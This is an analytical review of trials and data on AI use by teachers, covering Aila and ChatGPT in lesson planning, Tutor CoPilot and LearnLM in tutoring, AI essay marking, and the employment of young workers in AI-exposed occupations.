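Hills and Henkel (2026) write in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* that the entire saving came from the 7% of lessons. The trial can't show this, because NFER randomised schools rather than lessons. This inference holds only if those lessons would have taken much longer to plan than the rest.

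Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which teachers don't often need to do because for most lessons they have last year's slides or a scheme of work that the school has bought. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, told Hills and Henkel that planning from scratch is "really time-consuming", particularly for teachers early in their careers.

A calculation shows how different the lessons would have to be. Suppose a teacher has 25 lessons a week, so that 7% is 1.75 lessons, and that Aila saves no time on the others:

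| Share of the planning that Aila saves | Time an Aila lesson would otherwise take | Time for each other lesson |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 28 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three quarters | 37 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Half | 56 minutes | 4 minutes |
| A quarter | 112 minutes | Almost none |

The last row is impossible in practice, so Aila would have to save much more than a quarter of the work. The first three rows are conceivable, since a new lesson on the Vikings could easily take 40 minutes to plan, while one that the teacher taught last year might take five. But given the averages in the right-hand column, teachers could have planned very few lessons from scratch without Aila. Many teachers also had to adapt what Aila produced, which makes the first row unlikely. Planning from scratch can therefore explain the whole saving only if teachers used Aila for nearly all of their most time-consuming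 lessons and it did most of the planning.

The restriction on Oak's website could have made those lessons slower for the comparison group. A teacher who would normally have downloaded an Oak lesson on the Vikings had to find or write another one, while a teacher with Aila could get much of the same content through the tool. The trial would then overstate how much time Aila saves teachers who are free to use Oak's website. The restriction can't explain savings on the other 93% of lessons, though, because neither group was allowed to use the website for those.

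The freedom to use other AI tools might account for some of them. If comparison teachers used ChatGPT, that would have narrowed the gap between the groups. But an invitation to try Aila may have made teachers think of AI more often, and many of them preferred other tools. Any time they saved with ChatGPT would then count towards the Aila group's total but not towards the 7%. Teachers also recorded in NFER's diaries which sources they had used, so the diaries could show whether the Aila group used other AI more.

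Sharing lesson plans could have had a similar effect. Since NFER assigned whole schools to one group or the other, a teacher might have taught from a plan that a colleague had made with Aila, and so saved time without using the tool.

Finally, the diaries may exaggerate the saving. Few people know to within half an hour how long they spent planning last week, especially if they did it in pieces over several evenings. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out across 464 teachers, but teachers who had been told they were testing a way to save time may have consistently rounded their hours down. To turn a true saving of 14 minutes into a reported 49, they would have had to understate their preparation by an average of 35 minutes a week compared with the other group. That seems a lot for rounding alone, but rounding could explain part of the gap.

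The saving in the ChatGPT trial is also puzzling, though less so. If all lessons had taken equally long to prepare, the third for which teachers used ChatGPT would have needed about 27 minutes a week. Teachers saved 25 minutes, more than nine tenths of that, although they typically used ChatGPT for only one or two activities in a lesson. The rules on Oak's website and other AI tools can't explain this, because neither applied in this trial. Possible explanations in both trials are that teachers chose when to use the tool, presumably when they had the most to prepare, and that they reported their own hours.

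The Aila teachers who used the tool more also saved more time, and this remained true when NFER excluded the first week and the half-term holiday. This is some evidence that Aila itself saved time, though enthusiastic users may have been quicker planners or recorded their time in ways that favoured the tool.

Aila probably saved teachers some time, mostly on lessons they would otherwise have written from scratch, but the 49 minutes is best read as the difference in time recorded between two groups of diaries. Diaries that recorded the time spent on each lesson, and whether the teacher had started from scratch, would resolve most of the uncertainty. EEF wants more research into which tasks teachers use Aila for.

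### Forty-nine minutes in a working week

For a teacher who works 50 hours a week, 49 minutes is 1.6% of the week. The 25 minutes in the ChatGPT trial are 0.8%, but that trial covered only about five hours of teaching a week. A teacher who saved time at the same rate on 20 hours of lessons would save about 1 hour 40 minutes, or 3.4% of the week. This may be optimistic, since older pupils' lessons could need more specialised material than GPT-3.5 could provide.

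Teachers' own estimates tend to be much higher. When Oak launched Aila, it said research with around 60 teachers had found a saving of about three and a half hours a week on lesson planning (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*). In the trial, teachers without Aila spent an average of only 3 hours 19 minutes a week on all their preparation, so Aila couldn't have saved the average teacher three and a half hours even if it had done all of it.

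The 60 teachers may have spent unusually long on planning or used the tool unusually often. The 49 minutes is presumably an average that includes the 19% of the Aila group who never opened the tool. Dividing it by 81%, the share who used the tool at least once, gives an effect of about an hour a week among users, still less than a third of Oak's figure.

At the start of the ChatGPT trial, teachers said they spent about two hours a week preparing the science lessons in question. Those with ChatGPT later reported 56 minutes, while those without AI reported 81.5 minutes. More than half of the drop of over an hour in the ChatGPT group therefore had nothing to do with the tool, but an estimate without a comparison group would have attributed all of it to ChatGPT. The summer term may have needed less preparation, or people may give lower figures in a weekly diary than when they describe a typical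 week.

Saving time also doesn't necessarily shorten teachers' working week. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, such as marking, though some reduced their workload. Kenney reported that in the YouGov poll of British teachers, more AI users said their workload was easier than said their hours were shorter, and one in ten said AI had added to their work. NFER's *Research digest April 2026* (2026) describes the improvement in teachers' working hours in recent years as modest. If most teachers who have taken up AI had cut their week by several hours, the national figures should show a bigger change.

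### Why newer teachers gained more

Aila most helped teachers who were new to the profession or less sure of their subject or how to teach it. Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) adds that newer teachers were more likely to create lesson plans with it. They have fewer old lessons to reuse, so they plan from scratch more often. Experienced teachers tended to prefer modifying their existing plans.

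This resembles the pattern among support workers at the US software company, where novices gained most from suggestions that experts didn't need. One difference is that Aila also saved more time for teachers who were confident with technology. Support workers only had to read a suggestion beside the chat, whereas teachers had to remember to open Aila and then work through a plan.

According to NFER's summary, teachers in the ChatGPT group who were less confident in science likewise spent less time preparing than others in the group, as did those who were good with technology or used ChatGPT for more of their lessons. People who are good with technology may plan quickly even without AI, so their result isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT saved them more time. The result for teachers less confident in science is stronger evidence, because one would normally expect them to take longer.

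The same teachers may be the least able to check the output. EEF warns that teachers still need to make sure AI materials are accurate, in a sensible order and right for their pupils. A physics specialist teaching biology may welcome a ready-made explanation of photosynthesis, but is less likely than a biologist to notice a mistake in it. In the checking-cost formula, such a teacher saves more on the draft but misses more errors. The quality panels should have picked up some of these errors, but NFER's summaries don't give separate quality results for less confident teachers.

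Only about half of the teachers in the ChatGPT trial found it easy to write good prompts and review the output, and teachers rarely refined a prompt to improve the first answer. Teachers in the Aila trial said they didn't use it more consistently partly because they had to adapt what they downloaded. Teachers in both trials used their tool less as the weeks went by. The decline is more informative for Aila, because it was free and followed the national curriculum, yet teachers still often preferred something else. A general chatbot can rewrite a single worksheet, which teachers need more often than a whole new lesson.

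### Do new teachers lose practice?

New teachers learn from planning lessons how to decide what pupils need to know first, which example will make it clear and what pupils are likely to misunderstand. The EEF is concerned that some tools could do all the planning, and that teachers' expertise would suffer. The fraction experiments with GPT-5 give some reason for this concern.

Teachers used Aila for 7% of lessons, or about 17 lessons over ten weeks at 25 lessons a week, and planned the rest in the usual way. If the explanation based on planning from scratch is right, these were the lessons in which a teacher would have had to make the most decisions. In that case, a new teacher could lose a large share of their practice in making these decisions while still preparing 93% of lessons without Aila.

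Oak National Academy is more hopeful. In its own early research, over half of the teachers surveyed said that Aila was making them think differently about how they plan. A beginner could learn from a well-structured plan, as new support workers seem to have learned from suggested replies. In the trial, however, fewer than one in five teachers felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. EEF suggests that this may be partly because many were already confident planners. The results may also differ because the teachers Oak surveyed had probably chosen to use Aila.

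None of these figures measures skill. NFER could ask the new teachers from both groups to plan a lesson on an unfamiliar topic without AI, then have experienced teachers rate the plans without knowing who had used Aila during the trial. Ten weeks of light use would probably make little difference to their skill, so a school would learn more by repeating the test with teachers who had planned with AI for their whole first year. EEF has set up a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including what happens when people let it do their thinking.

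### What the trials leave out about pupils

Neither trial measured how much pupils learned. The only planned outcomes in the ChatGPT trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), were preparation time, the quality of materials, and use of ChatGPT and the guide. NFER's plan for the Aila trial included diaries, surveys, samples of materials and a few school visits, but no pupil tests.

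EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* concludes that teachers could save time "without reducing the quality of their lessons", but the panel saw worksheets and plans rather than lessons. A teacher who has written an explanation may give it more fluently, or be better prepared for questions, than one who read it through the night before, even though the materials would look equally good.

Before researchers introduced any AI to maths teachers in Bogotá, Colombia, pupils did better where teachers spent more time planning, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* This is a reason to check whether cutting planning time harms pupils, but it doesn't prove that it would, because more committed teachers may both plan more and teach better. Teachers lose nothing by spending less time looking for a picture of a Viking ship,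 but they might by spending less time working out why a class keeps getting fractions wrong.

From February 2027, EEF's next trial will test a short guide to Microsoft's Copilot in English colleges, as described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. The trial will again mainly measure planning time and the quality of materials, but the researchers also plan to observe some lessons and may talk to students.

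## AI drafts in live tutoring and in marking

A teacher can correct an AI lesson plan the evening before the lesson, but a tutor chatting with a confused pupil has only seconds to judge a suggested reply. Marking allows more time, but a mistake can end up on a pupil's record. Unlike the English trials of lesson planning, the main trials of AI drafts in tutoring measured how well pupils did afterwards.

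### Suggested replies for tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors teach maths by text chat. The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, mostly aged 8 to 12, who were behind in maths. About half the tutors got Tutor CoPilot, an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

A tutor who wanted help pressed a button. The tool removed names from the last ten messages and sent the messages to the model with the lesson topic. It then showed the tutor three possible replies, each using a different teaching strategy, such as a hint or a simpler version of the question. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for a new one or pick another strategy. To write the model's instructions, the researchers had drawn on experienced teachers who thought aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes.

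Lessons end with a short test that pupils must pass before they can start the next topic. These are the shares of sessions in which they passed:

| Tutors | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

The ratings come from the company's observations before the trial. The table compares weaker tutors who had the tool with weaker tutors who didn't, which avoids the problem with Alibaba's estimates for its best and worst support workers. This comparison is good evidence that the tool helped weaker tutors. The evidence that it helped them more than it helped the best tutors is less firm, because the difference between the lowest- and highest-rated thirds (about 6 points after adjusting for experience) isn't quite statistically significant.

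Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions in which they had access to it. Dividing the effect of access by this share gives an estimated effect of 14 percentage points from using the tool. That estimate is probably too high, since a tutor who remembers a good suggestion can reuse it without the tool.

Wang and colleagues also trained a program to sort about 240,000 tutor messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning and about 10% less likely to offer generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" They also asked slightly more guiding questions. They gave away answers and explanations a little less often, but this difference could be due to chance.

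These changes are small in absolute terms. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and only 3% of them asked for an explanation, so a 10% increase means one more such question every six sessions. This can hardly explain the whole rise in the pass rate. Better wording may have mattered more. In interviews, tutors said the tool was good at explaining difficult ideas on the spot, such as the difference between a mean and a median. They also found some suggestions "too smart" for the pupils and had to simplify them.

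Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by a maths test at the end of the year. But pupils kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't, so few had much exposure to it, and the year-end scores showed no effect. They estimate that 30 sessions with the tool would lead a pupil to pass 1.2 more lesson tests (30 × 0.04). Earlier pupils' results suggest that this would raise the year-end score by only 0.024 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 16,000 pupils to detect an effect that small.

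The tool costs an estimated $20 per tutor a year, though it would cost more for tutors who used it in every session. Coaching costs at least $4,800 per teacher a year. The trial didn't compare the two, but at $20 even a small gain could be worthwhile.

### A broader tool with worse results

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes a trial in Türkiye by Sungu and colleagues. Secondary school teachers got a general AI tool for teaching and used it mostly to generate materials that they hardly changed. Test scores didn't change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers performed below the median, the opposite of the pattern at FEV Tutor. Pupils also became less motivated, although they had not heard that their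 teachers were using AI.

The two tools place different demands on a weak teacher. Tutor CoPilot suggests a few sentences about one mistake, and the pupil's next message shows whether they helped. A teacher with a generated worksheet has to judge whether it suits the whole class, and may not find out until the test. Walker and colleagues suggest similar explanations but point out that the trials can't show which difference mattered.

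### When a tutor approves every message

Tutor CoPilot made suggestions only when a tutor asked for them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which a model drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Eedi is a British maths platform, and LearnLM is a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google trained further for teaching. The trial ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

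When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, those in the comparison group saw a written hint about their mistake. The other 74 pupils chatted with a tutor, and Eedi randomly decided for each session whether the tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the probable misunderstanding, with instructions to ask guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

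| Pupils who were right on | Hint | Tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is little evidence of learning, because the pupils had just discussed that very question. The last row is the most interesting, because the pupils had to solve a new kind of problem without help. Those who had worked with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had worked with a tutor alone, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimate comes from 704 sessions with at most 74 pupils, and Eedi warned that the trial is "not definitive proof" that AI tutoring works.

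Another reason for caution about the 5.5 points is that the comparison includes only pupils who reached the next unit on the same day. Pupils did so after 75% of sessions with a tutor alone and 70% of those with LearnLM. If the pupils who ran out of time were mostly the slower ones, LearnLM's result would look slightly too good. On the other hand, three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the drafts. If they used these when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's benefit. The safest conclusion is that pupils did about as well with supervised drafts as with a tutor alone.

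A larger trial should narrow the range. Its registry entry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, describes a full school term, four groups and an independent standardised test. The plan was to recruit 1,200 pupils. Eedi has since announced in *Launched* that the trial has started.

### Does a high approval rate mean the tutor is unnecessary?

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The more widely quoted figure of 76.4% includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The reasons for the edits were:

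| Reason | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Pace, usually to let a pupil move on | 44.3% |
| Clarity or accuracy | 33.6% |
| Tone or personality | 19.5% |

The approval rate of about three quarters is for individual messages, and the share of whole conversations that needed no edits would be lower. A typical session had about eight turns. If all eight were drafts, each with an independent 74.4% chance of approval, only 9% of sessions would need no edits (0.744⁸). If half of the turns were the pupil's, the figure would be 31% (0.744⁴). Edits probably cluster in difficult sessions, which would raise both figures, but tutors would still have had to edit something in many conversations.

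The rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes the tutors missed. After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts again and found no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. But as the LearnLM Team describes it, this review covered the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any errors in the messages they had approved. Such errors may be very rare, since school maths is easy for current models and these tutors knew the subject well. Eedi could check by having other teachers read a random sample of the approved messages.

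The edits also don't prove that a person was needed. Some may have made no difference to the pupil, and a better model or better instructions could make others unnecessary. For example, one tutor liked to greet returning pupils by name, which LearnLM couldn't do properly because Eedi gave it no record of earlier sessions. Eedi could measure the value of edits that changed only pace or tone by sending the original draft in a random half of those cases, then comparing how long pupils stayed and how they did on the next unit.

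This matters because almost all of a session's cost is the tutor's time. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six played pupils. With LearnLM, a tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The number of sessions per hour therefore rose by only 16%, and the cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, of which the model accounts for less than half a penny. Removing the tutor would make sessions almost free, so schools and companies will be tempted to treat the 74% as permission to do so.

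### How closely AI marks agree with teachers' marks

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares human and AI marks for physics essays:

| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| AI without a mark scheme | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| AI with a mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| AI with a mark scheme and five sample essays | 64.0 | 4.3 |

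The mark scheme hardly helped, but the samples, which the researchers chose from across the range of human marks, removed most of the gap. A scheme may list a "clear argument" as a feature of a good essay without showing how clear the argument must be to earn a 70.

A similar average doesn't mean that the AI and the teachers agree about which essays are best. An AI that gave every essay 64 would match the average equally well but be useless. In the samples, the AI's marks were more bunched together than the teachers', so it may have distinguished too little between strong and weak essays.

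Schools can't correct for the difference by adding marks, because its direction varies. The AI graded these physics essays harshly, but *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which AI graded psychology essays more leniently than the instructors did. Agreement can also vary within a single piece of work. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) finds that AI scores can't replace teachers' grades even when both use the same criteria, and that the reliability of AI feedback depends on the kind of evidence the AI has to judge.

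One source of disagreement is how strictly to apply an answer key. In *AI-Educational Development Loop (AI-EDL)* (2025), the AI applied the key rigidly, while the teacher was flexible. For example, a pupil who writes that a plant "makes its own food from light" has understood photosynthesis, but could lose the mark if the key requires the word "photosynthesis".

Teachers' marks aren't a perfect standard either. The sociology paper cites evidence of racial and gender bias in marking, and of a halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier experience of a pupil affects the next mark. So when the AI's mark differs from the teacher's, the teacher may be wrong. This supports the lab-report paper's suggestion that teachers use AI to decide where to look more closely, for example by rereading the essays on which the two marks differ most.

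### Would a teacher drift towards the AI's mark?

Teachers who see an AI's mark before choosing their own may move towards it without noticing, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 66, but sees that the AI gave it 52 and moves a quarter of the way, to 62.5. The school's records would then show closer agreement between teacher and AI, although the AI hadn't become any more accurate.

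The halo effect makes this plausible, because it shows that information from outside the essay can change a teacher's mark. But studies that compare marks given separately, like the one on physics essays, can't measure it. Researchers could test it directly by giving teachers the same essays with an AI mark randomly raised or lowered by five points. If the final marks differed between the two versions, teachers would be following the AI at least partly.

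Until there is good evidence, the cautious approach is for teachers to choose a mark before seeing the AI's. They would save no time on the mark itself, but could still save some on the comments.

### More feedback rather than fewer hours

AI-drafted essay marks take a long time to check because a teacher has to read each essay to know whether its mark is right. If each of 30 essays takes six minutes to read and mark and four minutes to comment on, the whole set takes five hours. AI-drafted comments can save at most two of those hours, minus the time the teacher spends editing them. To save the other three, the teacher would have to stop reading the essays. Multiple-choice quizzes are much easier to check, but software could mark them long before language models existed.

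The Stanford SCALE Initiative says early evidence suggests that generative AI can reduce the time spent on grading. But in the two trials of AI-drafted feedback that Walker and colleagues review, teaching assistants at American universities gave more feedback rather than working shorter hours. In one, by Lu and colleagues, assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and the feedback was better. Their students improved their work more when revising it, but did no better on a later test. In the other, by Mahinpei and colleagues, assistants with AI drafts were more likely to comment and wrote longer comments, which students found about as useful as those written without AI.

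Written feedback may need less human correction than marks do. Meyer and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and teacher feedback in how well pupils in German secondary schools revised their writing or wrote afterwards. A comment that slightly misjudges an essay can still help the pupil, but a mark that is 14 points too low can change their grade.

*AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study with secondary teachers, reports that pupils doubted AI scores when friendly comments came with a low grade, and that teachers had to explain the scores. A fair measure of the time AI saves would include the time spent on these explanations. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), one engineering teacher compared AI to a new teaching assistant who gives quick first comments, but the teacher still made the final decision on grades.

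### The relational part of teaching

People often say that AI will leave teachers with the parts of the job that depend on knowing their pupils. Researchers have tested some claims of this kind much more than others.

**Noticing confusion or distress.** The most direct evidence that tutors notice these comes from their edits in the Eedi trial. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and all five tutors interviewed had seen pupils become frustrated. The tutors could tell from a few typed words that a pupil had had enough. This shows that they noticed something the model handled badly, but not that their edits helped, because no pupils used LearnLM without supervision. The model's instructions were also partly at fault, because they allowed it to "dig deeper" after a correct answer.

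The trial provides even less evidence about serious distress, which a short chat about a maths mistake will rarely reveal. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial of an AI app that improved American college students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The app was designed to support well-being, and its users were adults.

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford centre that studies tutoring, describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in American primary schools. Of the pupils left to use the tutor alone, 40–47% never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Check-ins and encouragement from a person got more pupils to start and increased use, but not to the level associated with learning gains, and reading scores didn't improve.

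It is less clear that motivation requires a lasting relationship. Matthew Kraft, an economist of education at Brown University, told Education Week (2026) that such relationships can help, but that personalised learning can also succeed without them. The Eedi trial can't settle this, because the screen looked the same whoever had drafted the messages, and LearnLM was instructed not to let pupils know it was a bot. Pupils had heard beforehand that tutors might use AI, but many presumably thought they were talking to a person. In the experiments on empathy, that belief alone made people welcome a reply more.

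**Order in a class.** Both tutoring trials consisted of one-to-one chats, so they provide no evidence about keeping thirty pupils at work. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a trial closer to an ordinary classroom, with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs while teachers set the goals and led discussions, and they learned more than in standard lessons. Teachers were present in both the Gemini and the standard lessons, so measuring their contribution would have required some classes to use Gemini without a teacher, which few schools would allow.

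The evidence here is what teachers say they would do. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), teachers disagreed more about marking than about any preparatory task. Some accepted AI marking if it came with a full set of criteria. Others refused it even for quizzes with an answer key, and the paper attributes the difference to whether pupils expect marking to show the teacher's own work. Eleven teachers wanted no AI in encouragement or emotional support.

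One teacher used AI to analyse pupils' marks question by question, but would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a pupil who had been in hospital. A school could enter the hospital stay in the system, and a current model would probably take it into account. But somebody would still have to decide how much allowance is fair, and explain the grade to the pupil's parents and to others who wanted the same allowance.

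## Young workers' jobs in payroll and tax records

Payroll and tax records can show whether people are finding it harder to get a job, because they cover thousands of employers and include each worker's age and occupation. Trials can't show this because they follow people who already have a job. In American records, employment among people in their early twenties has been declining in the occupations where language models could do the most work. Danish records show a similar decline, but workplaces that encouraged the use of AI chatbots don't seem to have caused it.

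### Ranking occupations and comparing ages

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. It was first published in August 2025, and the August 2026 version includes data up to June 2026. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the US software company.

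To rank occupations, they used scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how far a language model could take over each task in an American database of what occupations involve. They then divided the occupations into fifths:

| Exposure to AI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Cleaners, plumbers |
| Second | Waiters, electricians |
| Third | Nurses, most schoolteachers |
| Fourth | Financial analysts, lawyers |
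| Highest | Support workers, accountants, software developers |

The score describes what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses one for the job. Five other measures of exposure gave similar results.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

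The 19% figure is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a support worker widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed one. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57% of people aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the loss there and the growth elsewhere nearly cancel out, and the age group's total employment fell by only 1.9%.

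Young people in exposed occupations might also work for firms that are struggling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If an insurer hires fewer people in every occupation, the estimates are unaffected, but they change if it hires fewer young support workers and as many young security guards as before. They repeated the comparison for each age group, so the results for older workers at these firms serve as a check on those for the young. The estimates for older workers are close to zero. Those for the youngest suggest a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

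The within-firm estimates also changed more than the simple comparison when the researchers improved their data. Earlier versions of the study gave these estimates as their main result, a decline of 13% in July 2025 and 16% that September. Those figures don't form a series with the new 19%, which comes from the simple comparison. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 12% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, of which customer support is the second largest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows employment of support workers falling noticeably in the 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 age groups and growing in every older group. This growth may not be typical of the industry, because the study includes only firms that survived the whole period, and their total employment grew twice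 as fast as the country's.

### Fewer hired rather than more dismissed

Young workers have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap in young workers' employment between the two groups came from differences in hiring, which is consistent with employers freezing recruitment, as many support departments have.

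Dominski and Lee reach the same conclusion in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). Employment of young people fell in exposed occupations, but unemployment among them didn't rise. The statistics count a support worker who loses their job as an unemployed support worker, but they don't count someone who never got the job that way. Fewer young people entered these occupations from unemployment or from outside the labour force, although this result is only borderline significant.

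California may be an exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from the state's unemployment insurance claims that layoffs have become more common among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, but ADP's figures leave out bonuses, which are a large part of pay in finance.

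### Where AI does the task and where it helps

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, or keeps returning error messages until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the user revises a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check their own work.

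The researchers scored each occupation on both kinds of use and on total use, then estimated the three effects together. These are the changes in employment associated with a score one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical distance between an occupation and the average:

| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (not significant) |
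| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (not significant) | +1.5% (borderline) |

This is probably the best evidence in the study that AI plays a part, since it is hard to see why high interest rates would mainly hurt young people in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. The figure for the youngest workers is similar, at −8.4%, when based on newer conversations from data released between September 2025 and April 2026. Customer support is among the occupations with the most automation in these data.

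The labels are cruder than they sound, though. If a support worker asks Claude for a complete reply and then edits it, Anthropic would probably count this as automation, even though a person still decides what the customer reads.

Beginners lose out even though beginners at the software company gained most from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the link isn't significant after adjusting for education.

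Customer support may not fit this explanation well. The software company's assistant was trained on experts' chats and passed some of the experts' tacit knowledge on to beginners. An employer can use such a tool to train new people faster, or to handle the same number of chats without replacing workers who leave. The productivity gain is the same in both cases, so a trial that measures only productivity doesn't show how hiring will change.

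### Interest rates, over-hiring and other rival causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Other economists have proposed causes that have little to do with it. Several of these can be tested by adjusting for the characteristics of each occupation:

| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
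|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point to this as a possible cause of the gap. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't rule out this explanation, because the adjustment relies on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods. Office work may have responded differently in 2022.

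Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, but leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

**Trends that began before ChatGPT.** Frank and colleagues (2026) find that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out. The payroll data also show a decline before then. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. It has since fallen by another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a boom, the fall should have stopped at the old level.

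That is a fair reply, but the speed of the decline supports the sceptics, because it didn't increase after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or a little under 5 a year. AI could have started causing the decline just as the correction was ending, but some slower change could also have caused both parts of it. According to the dashboard's notes, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of adjustments, and the earlier part was probably not due to AI.

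**Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for working from home, which may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to apply the same method to the ADP records and still found a link. The two studies use different data and define junior workers differently.

**A slow labour market.** When companies hire and fire few people, those who don't yet have a job suffer most. Graduates often start their first full-time job at 22 or later, so a general slowdown could hit the exposed occupations harder at this age. But the same gap appears among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

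Adjusting for education halves the estimate. The smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI if graduates have struggled for other reasons, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer. Education is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

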